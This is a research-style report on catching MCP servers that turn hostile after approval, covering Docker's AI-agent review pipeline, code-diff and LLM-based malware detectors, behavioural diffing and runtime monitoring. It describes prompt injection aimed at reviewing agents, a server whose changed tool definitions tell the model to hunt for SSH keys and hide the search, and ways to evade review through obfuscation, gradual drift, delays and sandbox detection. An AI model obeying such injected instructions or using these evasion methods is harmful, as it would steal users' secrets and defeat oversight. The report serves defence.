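Reviewing tool definitions is a lot of work because they change so much. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 32.5% of the tools in servers' first versions had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had been removed. Reviewers also have to collect the old and new definitions themselves, since the official registry doesn't store them. Kraishan recommends that the registry keep a version history of tool definitions and publish the differences in a form clients can read. A remote server that moved to a different host would then count as a breaking release and need the user's consent again.

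### How Docker reviews its catalogue

Docker, whose software runs programs in containers, offers a catalogue of MCP servers packaged as container images. Docker (2025) described how it reviews updates to them:

1. Each server that Docker builds has a pin to one commit in the publisher's source repository. Docker's automated checks reject an entry without a pin.
2. Every night, a program looks for newer commits in those repositories.
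3. If it finds one, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that people can examine before merging it. Each server gets its own pull request, and the only thing it proposes is moving the pin.
4. Two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read what changed between the old and new commits. They write a report and attach a risk label.
5. A critical finding blocks the merge. High and medium findings produce warnings, and lower ones pass.
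6. A maintainer reads the report and makes the final decision.

One published report covers 23 commits to the toolkit of Stripe, a payment company. Stripe had rearranged folders, deleted evaluation code, added new packages and tightened the permissions of its release workflows. The agents rated the update a medium risk. Few people would read 23 commits carefully for every update, so an AI reviewer helps most with updates like this one.

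Docker was still reading the reports by hand in December 2025, but it planned to merge most updates automatically once it had tuned the criteria. Automatic merging would remove an important safeguard. Under the published rules, a high-risk finding is only a warning, so a person would have to stop a hostile update that the agents rated high rather than critical.

The pins cover only servers that Docker builds itself. Publishers can instead build and maintain their own images under a community-built tier.

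### Why the reviewing agents are isolated

An agent that reviews code has to read text that an attacker may have written. A code comment or file name could contain an instruction to approve the change or send out the agent's credentials. Docker therefore treats its own reviewing agents as untrusted. Each agent runs in a container with a temporary, read-only copy of the code and no direct internet access. It can write to one folder, and a separate program takes only the report and a file of labels from that folder. The keys for the AI service stay outside the container, where a proxy adds them to outgoing requests.

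These measures keep a manipulated agent from stealing secrets or changing code, but it could still report that a hostile update is safe. Using two agents from different companies probably makes this less likely, since the same text would have to fool both. The main safeguard is still a person who reads the code or the report skeptically.

### What Docker has caught

As of December 2025, Docker had found no malicious update in the catalogue, though the agents had found logic errors with security implications. This is weak evidence about how well the workflow would catch an attack, because the workflow was new and Docker didn't report how many updates it had reviewed or test it by planting a hostile one.

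Monitoring later caught a hostile update on Docker Hub, Docker's public store of images, which has no such gate. On 22 April 2026, according to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026), an attacker used stolen credentials to publish malicious images of KICS, a tool that scans configuration files for security problems. The attacker overwrote five existing labels, including `latest`, and added two new ones. Docker's monitoring picked up the new image within about half an hour. Docker quarantined the images because the source project had no matching release and the provenance record named a repository created the day before.

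Docker caught this attack by comparing the package with its claimed source, before anyone had analysed the code. But the check ran after publication, so a few users had already downloaded the malicious images. Running the same check before adoption would have protected them.

Teams also need a way to stop automatic updates in an emergency. Attackers compromised the security scanner Trivy a few weeks before the KICS compromise. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* describes how Docker staff locked the company's builds of Trivy so that the automatic updater couldn't move them to the hostile release.

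### How well do programs spot hostile code?

The studies below cover static analysis, which examines code without running it. Recall is the share of hostile packages that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

Comparing versions predates MCP. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022) describes a detector that measured nine properties of each package and how they changed since the previous version. It also used the type of release and the time between releases, because attackers often publish several versions in quick succession or revive a package after years of inactivity. postmark-mcp fits the first pattern, although new projects also tend to publish often, and node-ipc fits the second.

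Language models can now read the code itself. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) planted malware in new versions of established programs such as gzip and OpenSSL, then gave models the differences between the old and new compiled files. GPT-5 mini's alarms were almost always right, but it missed more than a third of the infected versions. Compiled code is harder to read than source code, and GPT-5 mini was a small model even by 2025 standards, so current models reading source code should do considerably better.

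Detectors that read whole packages score higher. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) tested existing tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 harmless packages. IntelGuard, which is based on a language model, caught 93.8% of the malicious versions. Packj, an older static tool, caught 98.7% but also flagged 6,234 of the harmless packages, or about 86%. *CHASE* (2026) used language-model agents to investigate PyPI packages, with a median time of about four and a half minutes per package, and reports the best results of the three.

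Detection accuracy depends heavily on the choice of model. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models, whose average F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. Most of the models caught most of the malware but also flagged many safe packages. The best score is less impressive than it looks because the test used only 103 files, 10 of them malicious, and the harmless packages had at most 260 lines. Ryan and colleagues recommend using the models to choose packages for people to examine.

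Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, come closest to testing whether review catches hostile updates to an agent's tools. They wrote small tools, such as one that tidies text, and then hostile versions with the same name, description and visible behaviour. These secretly sent out a credentials file, placed an order or overwrote a note. A reviewer built from Cisco's MCP Scanner and the model GLM-5.3-Flash examined each new version before the agent could use it. It rejected 98.3% of the hostile versions and passed all 100 harmless ones. A comparable static review took about 18 seconds and cost less than half a US cent, so reviewing every update this way is affordable.

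The researchers then ran the same code through PyArmor, a tool that publishers use to hide Python source. The reviewer now rejected only 6.7% of the hostile versions, and the attack succeeded in 85% of tasks.

| Test | What the detector examined | Hostile versions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, GPT-5 mini | Differences between compiled programs | 54–64% | 2–4% of alarms |
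| *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, IntelGuard | Whole npm packages | 93.8% | 1.8% of alarms |
| *CHASE* | Whole PyPI packages | 98.4% | 0.4% of alarms |
| Kan and colleagues, readable code | New versions of small tools | 98.3% | None in 100 harmless versions |
| Kan and colleagues, hidden code | New versions of small tools | 6.7% | 7 in 100 harmless versions |

A sensible reviewer would reject code it can't read. SkillSpector, a scanner from Nvidia, rejected all three hostile tools with hidden code for that reason, but it also rejected all 20 harmless updates with hidden code. This is a minor drawback for a catalogue of open-source servers, since a publisher has little reason to hide code that is already public, but a bigger one for commercial servers.

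The size of a change was a poor indicator of whether an update was hostile. Kan and colleagues scored how similar each new file was to the original and looked for a cut-off that would block the hostile versions. Two of the three hostile versions were more similar to the original than any of 20 harmless updates that added a feature. A cut-off strict enough to block all three also blocked 22 of 40 harmless updates.

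### Do the big directories check again?

Most people won't review updates themselves, so what the directories inside their AI assistants do matters more.

OpenAI used to require developers to resubmit a plugin (an add-on that can include an MCP server) after editing a tool description, which meant long waits. One developer in the forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* waited about two weeks for approval. Another, in *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, hesitated to make small improvements in case approval took another 90 days.

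OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* now describes a faster process. OpenAI scans each published server daily, and tool changes that pass its automated checks go live without a new submission. If the checks flag a change to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the approved definition. New tools stay unavailable until OpenAI approves them. Developers can appeal to human reviewers. An altered definition still can't reach the model before a check, which keeps most of the benefit of the old snapshot, but most decisions are now automated.

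When a developer changes the files of a plugin listed in Anthropic's directory, Anthropic repeats the validation and security scan from the first submission, and the last published version stays available until a new one passes. But the developer of a listed MCP server just deploys the change. An earlier version of Anthropic's instructions for doing so, *Manage your listing after publishing*, said that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up the new tools on the next connection. The current text drops that sentence but doesn't describe any check on changed tools. In its April directory policy, Anthropic (2026) says it conducts "both initial and ongoing reviews". Both statements can be true if the ongoing reviews are occasional, but then a changed tool can reach users before anyone at Anthropic has looked at it.

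The depth of Anthropic's first review varies too. According to its review criteria, an automatic scan admits most servers under a "Community" label, and reviewers test each tool only for the "Verified" label. Also according to the criteria, Claude can run tools marked read-only without asking the user each time, so relabelling a tool as read-only after the scan might remove the prompt, as it can in VS Code.

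Microsoft is moving from fixed tool lists to automatic checks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The tool list has been part of each agent's package, so any change requires the developer to republish the agent, which takes days to weeks. Under a newer system, Copilot fetches the current list at run time and compares it with the last known one. Classifiers then screen each new or altered tool for hidden instructions and other harmful content before users can access it. Microsoft is introducing this first for its own agents. Administrators can't turn this feature off separately, so those who don't want tools to change this way have to block the whole agent.

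### The marketplace test

Many independent marketplaces appear to check much less. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a server that its researchers submitted as a test. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* adds that the nine did so without review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked the server. According to the Russian technology magazine Xakep, the server contained no real malware, and some of the marketplaces that accepted it have hundreds of thousands of visitors a month.

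The test submissions contained no malware, which makes the result a little less damning because a scanner that looks for theft had less to find. The test also covered first submissions, not updates. Still, a marketplace that doesn't examine a new server is unlikely to examine its next release, so the user or the package registry has to catch any hostile update the marketplace distributes.

In *MCP rug-pull attack worries mount* (Mello, 2026), Collin Abidi, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, says it took about ten minutes to get most of the way to publishing an MCP tool that could manipulate an agent. Abidi adds that scanners built for ordinary malware would struggle to detect an update with content aimed at the model.

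### Where review fails

Many npm packages contain minified code, which a build program has compressed by shortening names and removing line breaks. Standard comparison tools work line by line, so a tiny edit to minified code marks an entire, enormous line as changed. The hostile loader in dforge-mcp was on one line of a 99-kilobyte file. Unlike deliberately hidden code, minified code is too common for a reviewer to refuse. The best answer is to review the readable source and build the package from it, as Docker does.

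Attackers can also spread a hostile change across several updates that each look harmless, a pattern Shen and colleagues describe as gradual drift. One release might add a general function for sending web requests, the next a function for reading settings, and a third a line that connects them. A reviewer who sees only the latest changes might approve all three. Comparing each release with the last version that someone read in full would help. Docker said it intended to regularly review entire codebases as well as individual updates.

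Outside reviewers can't read a remote server's code, so OpenAI's daily scan and Microsoft's classifiers would both miss an operator who started copying customers' data without changing the tool definitions.

The people reading the reports also get tired. IntelGuard's results imply false alarms on about 1.5% of harmless packages. If one update in 10,000 were hostile, a detector with that rate would raise about 150 false alarms for each real one. After the first hundred, a maintainer will probably start approving flagged updates without much thought. IntelGuard's precision was 98% in a test where almost half the packages were malicious, but it would be below 1% if only one in 10,000 were.

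A catalogue can reduce alarms by covering fewer servers or by checking each flagged update more thoroughly, for example by having a second, stronger model examine it before a person does. Loosening the criteria also reduces alarms, but a one-line change like the one in postmark-mcp would be among the easiest to miss.

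## How does behavioural diffing work, and what has it caught?

In behavioural diffing, a tester runs the old and new versions of a server on the same tasks and compares what they do. Reviewers who read code can't get far when the publisher hides it, as Kan and colleagues found with PyArmor, but behavioural diffing relies on actions that hidden code still has to take. To steal a file, a program has to open it and send its contents somewhere, and the operating system handles both requests however unreadable the source is.

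### The method

1. Choose a baseline, normally the last version that someone approved, and install it with the dependencies it had at the time.
2. Write a list of tasks. For an MCP server these are tool calls with fixed arguments, such as sending a particular message to a test address.
3. Run each version through the list in its own sandbox, with fake credentials and no route to the real internet.
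4. Record the network addresses each version contacts, the sensitive files and environment variables it reads, the files it writes and the processes it starts.
5. Put the records into a standard form. Temporary folder names and process numbers change on every run, so the tester replaces them with placeholders.
6. Remove the remaining noise by running the old version a second time. A difference between two runs of the same code can't come from the update.
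7. Subtract the old version's record from the new one's, and show a person what is left.

The dependencies in step 1 are easy to get wrong. If the tester reinstalls the old version with current versions of its libraries, a library that became malicious last week runs on both sides of the comparison, so its malicious behaviour won't show up as a difference.

The subtraction works on sets. F(v) is the set of distinct actions, in standard form, that the tester records while version v works through the tasks. The new behaviour is

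```
F(new) − F(old)
```

which means every action in the first set that is missing from the second. Suppose the old version contacts api.example.com and writes a log file. The new version does both, and also reads the user's SSH key and contacts a second address. F(old) has two members and F(new) has four, so the tester reports the key and the second address.

The formula ignores how often something happens, so a server that already uploads one file to a storage service could start uploading a thousand undetected. It also excludes everything the baseline did, so a server that was already hostile when approved keeps passing. An action that none of the tasks triggers is in neither set, so the formula misses it. F contains only the kinds of action the tester chose to record, and whether the diff catches the postmark-mcp update depends on that choice.

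### Removing noise

Servers rarely do exactly the same thing twice, because replies contain timestamps and random identifiers, and parallel jobs finish in a different order each time. *Diffy* (2015) describes how engineers at Twitter, now X, handled this when testing web services for bugs. Their tool sends each request to the new version of a service and to two copies of the old one. It compares the new version with one of the old copies, and the two old copies with each other.

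The result from a single request can still be misleading. If a reply includes a random yes or no, the two copies of the old version agree half the time, and the new version differs from them in half of those cases, so a quarter of all requests raise a false alarm. Diffy therefore counts how often each kind of difference appears across all requests. Engineers can ignore a difference when the new version disagrees with the old one about as often as the old one disagrees with itself.

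For an MCP server, the simplest equivalent is to run the old version several times and include every action from those runs in F(old). This can let an attacker's actions go unnoticed. If a server normally contacts a different machine at a large cloud provider on each run, the tester may record only the provider's name. A malicious update that contacts a machine the attacker rents from the same provider would then show no new action.

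### Earlier tools

Researchers ran suspicious packages in sandboxes well before MCP, though mostly one version at a time. LATCH, a 2022 system discussed in *You Can Run But You Can't Hide*, installs a package in a cloud sandbox and checks its system calls (its requests to the operating system) against a policy the user sets. It covers only installation, but more than 40% of software supply chain attacks start when a program runs the package.

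*Introducing Package Analysis* (Brown and Wheeler, 2022) presents an Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) project that runs packages from public registries and records the files, addresses and commands they use. In one month it identified more than 200 malicious packages on PyPI and npm. Most were lookalikes with a simple script that sent the machine's name back to the package's author, and Brown and Wheeler thought researchers hunting for bug bounties had probably written them. The project aimed to compare a package's behaviour over time, but the announcement also lists this as a future goal. *Pack-A-Mal* (2025) extends the same tool so that it imports and runs packages in the sandbox and includes system calls in its reports.

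*You Can Run But You Can't Hide* describes a modified version of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. It restricts a package's new version to the built-in modules and global objects that the old version's source code uses. The researchers replayed ten past attacks in which a harmless npm package had turned hostile. The restriction stopped nine of them, because the hostile code needed a module or global object that the last harmless version had never used. In five of those nine cases the block also crashed the program, so users would have noticed. The researchers couldn't trigger the tenth attack, so they didn't count it as stopped.

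Nine out of ten is a good result, but those packages had narrow functions. The harmless version of one, rate-map, used no built-in modules, so the file access its attacker needed stood out. An MCP server usually has network access from its first release, and often file access too, so an attack needs to add fewer new capabilities that a diff could detect.

### Preflight

*Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of running two versions of a package and comparing their behaviour. It checks Python packages before a particular program uses them. It reads the program's source code to find which packages the program imports and which of their functions it mentions. It rejects any package without an exact version, because the result has to apply to one specific release.

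OpenAI's model gpt-5.4-mini then writes a harness, a short test script that calls each of those functions. An ordinary program checks that the script is valid and calls every function. If it rejects the script, the model gets the reasons and one chance to revise. The researchers needed nine harnesses, which cost about three US cents in total. Four passed at once and five passed after a revision.

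Preflight runs the harness in a restricted Docker container, on both versions when a suitable older one exists. It logs system calls, redirects all lookups of internet addresses to a sinkhole (a dummy server inside the sandbox), and compares the file system before and after. F contains the addresses, sensitive environment variables, lasting file writes, programs started and types of system call. The verdict is "malicious" if the difference contains two or more critical items, "suspicious" if it contains one, and "clean" if it contains none. Jandali and colleagues had also planned to have a larger model weigh the evidence, but every request was too long for it, so this rule decided all the cases. Preflight signs the verdict together with hashes of the program and its lock file, and a separate checker lets the program run only if the verdict is clean and the hashes still match.

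The researchers tested behavioural diffing on four real attacks. One was on LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and they tested that attack twice with different test programs.

| Package and use | Versions compared | Critical items found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, as a client | 1.82.6 and 1.82.7 | None | Clean |
| LiteLLM, as a proxy server | 1.82.6 and 1.82.7 | 2 addresses, 12 programs started | Malicious |
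| Ultralytics | 8.3.40 and 8.3.41 | 3 addresses, 3 paths to the download tool curl | Malicious |
| ctx | 0.1.2 and 0.2.2 | 3 addresses | Malicious |
| DurableTask | Hostile version only | 3 addresses | Malicious |

The two LiteLLM rows concern the same pair of releases. The hostile code was in the part that runs a proxy server, which a program that only makes client calls never reached. Jandali and colleagues treat "clean" as the right answer for that program. This is reasonable, because any edit to the program changes its hash and forces a new check. "Clean" would be the wrong answer for an MCP server, because the model decides which tools to call and a user can't rely on it never calling a particular one.

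The researchers had fixed only the client test in advance. They added the proxy test separately and labelled it exploratory, and it exercised the part of the package that the attackers had altered. The two results therefore show that Preflight detects hostile code its tests reach, but they give little evidence of how often tests written without knowing which part was altered would reach it.

Jandali and colleagues also compared two ways of testing Ultralytics and ctx. With everything else in the set-up the same, Preflight found both attacks when the harness called the functions that the program used, but neither when the harness only imported the package. An MCP server test that only starts the server and reads its tool list would have the same weakness, because it wouldn't run the code behind the tools. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show that a language model writes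 better harnesses than a simple program given the same functions.

### What the verdicts rest on

Two of the three addresses behind DurableTask's "malicious" rating belonged to the sandbox (the sinkhole and Docker's own address service). Only check.git-service.com came from the package, and under Preflight's rule one item means "suspicious". DurableTask also had no older version for comparison, so the case doesn't test diffing.

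The same may have happened with ctx. Its verdict counts three addresses, but the paper mentions only one new one. If the old version never tried to use the network, the sandbox's addresses would be missing from F(old), so subtraction wouldn't remove them. If that is what happened, ctx should have been "suspicious" too. Ultralytics remains "malicious" either way, with one new address and one new program. The mistake would make no difference to these users, since Preflight blocks anything that isn't clean, but it would matter to anyone who lets "suspicious" packages through.

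The researchers had also listed in advance the kinds of behaviour each attack should show. Preflight observed every expected behaviour only for Ultralytics. It missed ctx and the LiteLLM proxy test reading environment variables, and both expected behaviours in DurableTask. This is partly because a sandbox interrupts an attack. A downloader that can't reach its server never gets the second stage, so the tester never sees what that stage does. The first suspicious connection is still enough to decide whether to install an update.

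Preflight examined the remaining three attacks by comparing two versions, and it caught all three when the tests reached the hostile code. With so few cases, the true detection rate for such attacks could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. All three attacks were already known. Comparing live traffic with a baseline has exposed at least one unknown attack. Sharma (2025), in *Harden-Runner detection*, reported that an unexpected network address revealed the compromise of tj-actions/changed-files, a component that many automated builds used.

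### False alarms

Preflight also raised no false alarms on the 100 harmless packages in its test. If its true false-alarm rate were 2.95%, the chance of that result would be 0.9705^100, or about 5%, so the test rules out rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, assuming the 100 packages are typical.

This is probably not the rate for updates. Jandali and colleagues give the exact pair of versions for three of the attacks but name no older versions for the harmless packages. When Preflight has no older version, it compares the package with an empty set. A clean result then shows that the package did nothing suspicious in the test, but not how often a harmless update does something new. If the harmless packages were tested this way, the DurableTask case suggests that the tests were also very mild. The sandbox's own two addresses counted as critical items in that case, which is enough for a "malicious"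 verdict, so a harmless package that tried to reach the internet even once would probably have raised an alarm.

Older studies of npm measured updates directly, with very different results. *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* found that 14.7% of patch updates and 62.5% of major updates needed a new capability. *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (2021) replayed a year of updates and found that only 27 (0.5%) of the updates to the most popular libraries needed more permissions than the previous version.

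Most of the gap probably comes from how finely each study divides up behaviour. The 2021 system has four permissions: network, files, starting processes, and all of these. The other study counts every module and global object separately. Coarse categories cause few alarms partly because many packages already have all permissions. In the 2021 study, such packages accounted for 33% of updates among the top libraries and 86% among applications. Updates to these packages can't add any permissions, so they cause no alarm even when an attacker has taken over the package.

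Kraishan's census includes 37,160 version changes, roughly four in a year for each server with more than one version. To give an idea of the workload, the table applies three possible false-alarm rates to these changes.

| False-alarm rate | Alarms a year for the whole registry | Alarms a year for a user with ten servers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, coarse permissions in npm | about 190 | 0.2 |
| 3%, the upper bound from Preflight | about 1,100 | 1 |
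| 14.7%, fine-grained list, npm patch updates | about 5,500 | 6 |

None of these rates comes from MCP servers, and a few very active publishers raise the average number of updates. The highest rate is probably too high for tests that run the code, because it counts everything the source code mentions, even in parts that a user's tasks never run. Even so, someone with ten servers would get one alarm a month or less and could investigate it, while a registry would get between one every two days and fifteen a day. If one update in 10,000 were hostile, a 3% rate would mean about 300 false alarms for each real one, roughly twice as many as code review with IntelGuard would raise. A registry would therefore need a second check here too.

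Legitimate new features often need new network addresses, and better noise removal won't filter these out. Release notes can help distinguish them from suspicious ones. A new address is much more worrying in a release that claims only to fix a spelling mistake than in one that adds support for a new service.

### What changes for MCP servers

Preflight bases its tests on the program that uses a package. An MCP server has no such program, since a model chooses the calls during a conversation. Testing is easier in one respect, because the tool list gives the name and inputs of every tool. The tester can call them all, and needs a language model only to write sensible arguments. Tracing system calls works for servers written in any language.

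The tester has to supply a stand-in for each outside service that a server calls, and the stand-in must answer plausibly. The code published by Snyk shows that postmark-mcp makes a test call to Postmark when it starts and shuts down if the call fails. In a sandbox with no stand-in for Postmark, both versions would exit before offering any tools, and the diff would be empty. That would look like a clean result in the final report, so the tester also has to treat a server that fails to start as untested.

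A tester should also record what the server sends back, including tool definitions and results, because a hostile server can use that text to steer the model.

Several tools from 2026 do parts of behavioural diffing. *mcp-recorder* records a series of requests to an MCP server and its replies, later sends the same requests to the changed server, and lists every difference in the replies. The user can tell it to ignore fields that always vary, such as timestamps. In *How to do Regression Testing for MCP Servers*, Mokrousov presents it as a way for maintainers to notice accidental changes, and suggests running it regularly against servers that other people control.

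Mokrousov's examples have serious gaps as security tests. The test for monday.com's server requests the list of more than 20 tools but calls none of them. The test for Tavily, a search service, calls tools without an API key, so every reply is an error message. Neither test would catch a hostile change to the code that does a tool's work.

*trip-test* replays saved calls and checks that the server still matches them. Das's *I built a replay testing tool for MCP servers* describes mcpscope, which replays calls recorded in production. These calls are a good source of realistic tasks, but a replay fails only if a call returns an error or takes too long. *Why Diffing Your MCP Server Matters* describes mcp-server-diff, which starts both versions of a server but compares only what they advertise, such as their tool definitions.

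Nyuway offers a sandbox that looks at side effects instead. It starts a server in a container, calls every tool with made-up arguments, and logs address lookups, new processes and file writes. According to its documentation, it doesn't log file reads or the contents of requests. It also judges each version alone, so it flags normal behaviour. It flagged the official git server because the server can commit changes, and a server for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, because it took 106 seconds to answer. Nyuway compares that delay to the initial silence of some malware, but the sandbox had caused it by blocking a connection that the server kept retrying. The previous version would presumably have waited just as long, so subtracting its behaviour would remove the finding.

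The replay tools therefore compare against a baseline but check only replies or definitions, while Nyuway's sandbox records side effects without a baseline to compare them with. Since Nyuway can export its log in a fixed format, a developer could run two versions of a server in the sandbox and diff the logs with a short script.

### The two versions of postmark-mcp

This comparison is inferred from the code Snyk published, not from a test. It assumes that version 1.0.16 contained the same hostile line as 1.0.18 and that the sandbox includes a working imitation of Postmark. The task is a call to the `sendEmail` tool with one test recipient.

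| What the tester records | Version 1.0.15 | Version 1.0.16 | Reported as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | Postmark | Postmark | Nothing |
| Environment variables | Postmark token, default sender, message stream | The same | Nothing |
| Files written and processes started | None | None | Nothing |
| Tool definition | The original | The same | Nothing |
| Reply to the client | "Email sent successfully!", message ID, recipient, subject | The same, with another ID | Nothing, if the tester ignores the ID |
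| Contents of the request to Postmark | One recipient | Two recipients | A blind copy to giftshop.club |

A comparison like Preflight's would pass this update. F(new) and F(old) would be identical because the theft used an address the server had always contacted and a token it had always read. A replay tool would also pass it, since the reply mentions only the recipient the user chose.

The contents of the request reveal the hostile change. The tester has to read them unencrypted, which is possible because the imitation of Postmark is the other end of the connection. The tester could, for example, write a rule for each service that extracts the destinations, such as email recipients, chat channels or shared folders, and adds them to F. The difference would then contain only the stranger's address.

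Another way is to compare the whole request field by field, running the old version twice to identify noise. With fixed arguments, the only new field would be the blind copy, and the tester would find it without knowing anything about email. This takes less work per service, but it would also report every harmless change to a server's requests. Rules about destinations are probably worth the effort for the few services that can send data to strangers.

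The choice of task also matters because only `sendEmail` adds the copy. A tester who sent a templated message, listed the templates and fetched the delivery statistics would have called three of the four tools and found nothing.

Koi says its scanner flagged "suspicious behavior changes" in version 1.0.16, but it hasn't published its method, and the detection may not have involved behavioural diffing. Koi traces the finding to line 231 of the code, so its engine may have compared the source of the two versions without running either.

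### Code that doesn't run during the test

Calling every tool once doesn't test every path through each tool's code. If hostile code acts on a random fraction p of calls, n test calls all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. When the code acts on one call in a hundred, 100 test calls miss it 37% of the time and 300 calls miss it 5% of the time. Running a few hundred calls in a sandbox takes few resources, so random triggers are manageable.

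Attackers more often make the malicious behaviour depend on a specific condition, and then repeating the same calls hardly helps. A version of postmark-mcp that copied only messages containing the word "password" would pass any number of tests with the text "hello". Tasks that resemble real use, such as password resets and invoices for a mail server, offer better protection. Calls recorded in production would be better still, but they contain private data, so the tester has to replace names and keys without changing the features that might trigger an attack.

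The earlier incidents give a rough idea of what behavioural diffing would have caught. The table is again inferred from the published descriptions, and assumes that the tester had an earlier harmless version for comparison.

| Hostile code | Would it show up as new behaviour? |
|---|---|
| dforge-mcp 0.2.21 | Yes, because the loader ran whenever the server started |
| mcp-search-server, July 2026 | Yes, once it contacted an outside address on every run |
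| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | Only with a call to `sendEmail` and a comparison of request contents |
| Malware with a delay of two to four days, February 2026 | The first part would; the second only in a very long run |
| AsyncAPI, July 2026 | Uncertain, because it avoided machines that looked like test environments |
| node-ipc 12.0.1 | Only if the test ran from the file path the attacker had in mind |

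Testers can do something about each of the last three. A sandbox can shorten a program's waits, so that four days pass in minutes. It can also imitate an ordinary developer's machine, with documents, a browser history and no obvious tracing software, though attackers will keep finding signs that give it away. A company is in the best position to test for code aimed at it, because it can run the new version in a copy of its own environment, with its own file paths, which a public catalogue testing on behalf of everyone can't do.

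Gradual changes can also evade the comparison. Once users have approved a harmless feature that contacts a new address, that address is part of F(old), and a later release can misuse it unnoticed. Comparing against an older, fully examined baseline helps, as it does in code review, but it also shows people changes they have already approved.

Most behavioural diffing doesn't work on remote servers, because users can't run the operator's old and new code side by side. They can only compare current replies with ones that a tool like *mcp-recorder* saved earlier. That would reveal a server that starts returning false results or hidden instructions for the recorded calls. It would miss an operator who secretly keeps the requests, since the replies wouldn't change.

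## Can a server that turns hostile be caught while in use?

Tests before release miss code that stays dormant until testing is over. They also miss changes to remote servers, because those changes need no release. A local server that downloads its working code each time it starts has the same weakness as a remote one. Shen and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over the download site after the user has approved such a server, changing what the server does without touching its package. The first visible sign of any of these attacks, if there is one, comes during real use.

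### Hostile after the third call

Fogel (2026), in *Deadbugz*, describes an MCP server that the security company Pillar Security found in August 2026. The server behaved well at first, offering one tool to format text and another to summarise it, while counting each client's tool calls. Once the count reached three, it sent new tool definitions with instructions for the model to search the user's machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, and to hide the search from the user.

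A single GitHub account sent 23 proposed changes to unrelated AI and developer projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen of them added the server's address to a project's MCP configuration. When Fogel checked, maintainers had closed 19 and merged none through GitHub's normal process. The campaign is good evidence that attackers use delayed triggers against MCP clients, but there is no sign that it harmed anyone. The server was also new, so this was not a trusted server that turned hostile.

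A quick test that called each of the server's two tools once would have stopped one call before the server turned hostile. Even a third call would have returned ordinary text, because the hostile instructions were in the tool definitions, which the tester would have seen only by fetching the tool list again. A definition pin would have caught the change at the next fetch. However, the server also put hostile text into its prompts, which are ready-made instructions that an MCP server can offer alongside its tools, and a pin that covers only tool definitions would miss that text.

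The next attacker can just as easily choose three hundred calls, so making the test a little longer is a poor answer.

### Four places to watch

Monitoring means recording what a server does during real work and comparing it with its past behavior. A company can monitor in four places, and each misses something different.

| Where | What a log can contain | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Tool lists, calls, arguments, results and approvals | Anything the server does without telling the client |
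| Gateway between clients and servers | The same, for everyone whose traffic passes through it | The same |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made | The contents of encrypted requests, and everything on a remote server |
| Network | Destinations, times and amounts of data, plus contents if the company decrypts the traffic | Files read on the machine, and what a remote operator does with data it receives |

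A log of tool calls is the easiest record to keep but often the least useful, because a hostile server can act before the agent calls any tool. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports on servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and started a credential stealer before any tool call. In a test by the security company Apiiro, summarised in ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), the server fetched its payload about 18 seconds after launch. These servers were hostile from the start, but a hostile update can work the same way, as the one to dforge-mcp did. The client's log would have been empty, but the operating system and the network would both have recorded something.

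Network monitoring needs rules written for the purpose. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) tested two standard tools on eleven patterns of traffic. Suricata compared the traffic with known attacks, using 44,236 rules, and RITA looked for machines that contact an address at regular intervals, as malware often does. Neither raised a useful alarm, even when Sohail decrypted the traffic.

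This is weaker evidence of a blind spot than it sounds. None of the MCP traffic carried an attack, so it was correct to raise no alerts. RITA also gave a score of zero to two patterns that imitated malware, because the one-minute runs produced too few connections to analyse, so its zeros for MCP traffic can't establish the gap that Sohail sees in them. The safer conclusion is that the standard rules don't examine MCP messages at all. A company has to add its own, such as an alert when a local server contacts an address it has never used before.

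### What counts as normal

The simplest baseline for detecting a change in a server is its own early behaviour. Rostamzadeh and colleagues built test servers that turned hostile after a number of honest calls, and a defence called SHIELD that sits between client and server and learns from the first calls of a session. One check looks for missing fields and empty results. A second compares numbers, field names and record counts with the range in the early calls. A third asks a language model whether a result is plausible, though the main results come from the first two checks. When a check finds a serious enough problem, SHIELD withholds the result and gives the agent an error instead.

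SHIELD reduced the attacks' average success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%. It worked well on browser tasks, where the rate fell from 70.6% to 26.8%, but hardly at all on code repositories, where it fell from 70.0% to 64.7%. Repository records are large and vary a lot, so false values in them are harder to detect. The hardest attack to detect substituted genuine data about the wrong thing, such as a different company's share price, and still succeeded 74% of the time.

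SHIELD also raised false alarms on 7.7% of harmless calls. If the false alarms were independent, a session of 15 harmless calls would have a 70% chance of at least one. They probably cluster in some sessions, so the real figure should be lower, but it is still too high for a company to cut off a server at every alarm.

A monitor can also test a server by sending it calls. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a trusted server's replies to a bank of generated calls, then later repeats a secret selection of those calls and compares the replies. In one test, 64 randomly chosen calls were enough to reject every altered tool whose changes the bank could expose. Two other altered tools always passed because they differed from the originals only on inputs that the bank didn't contain.

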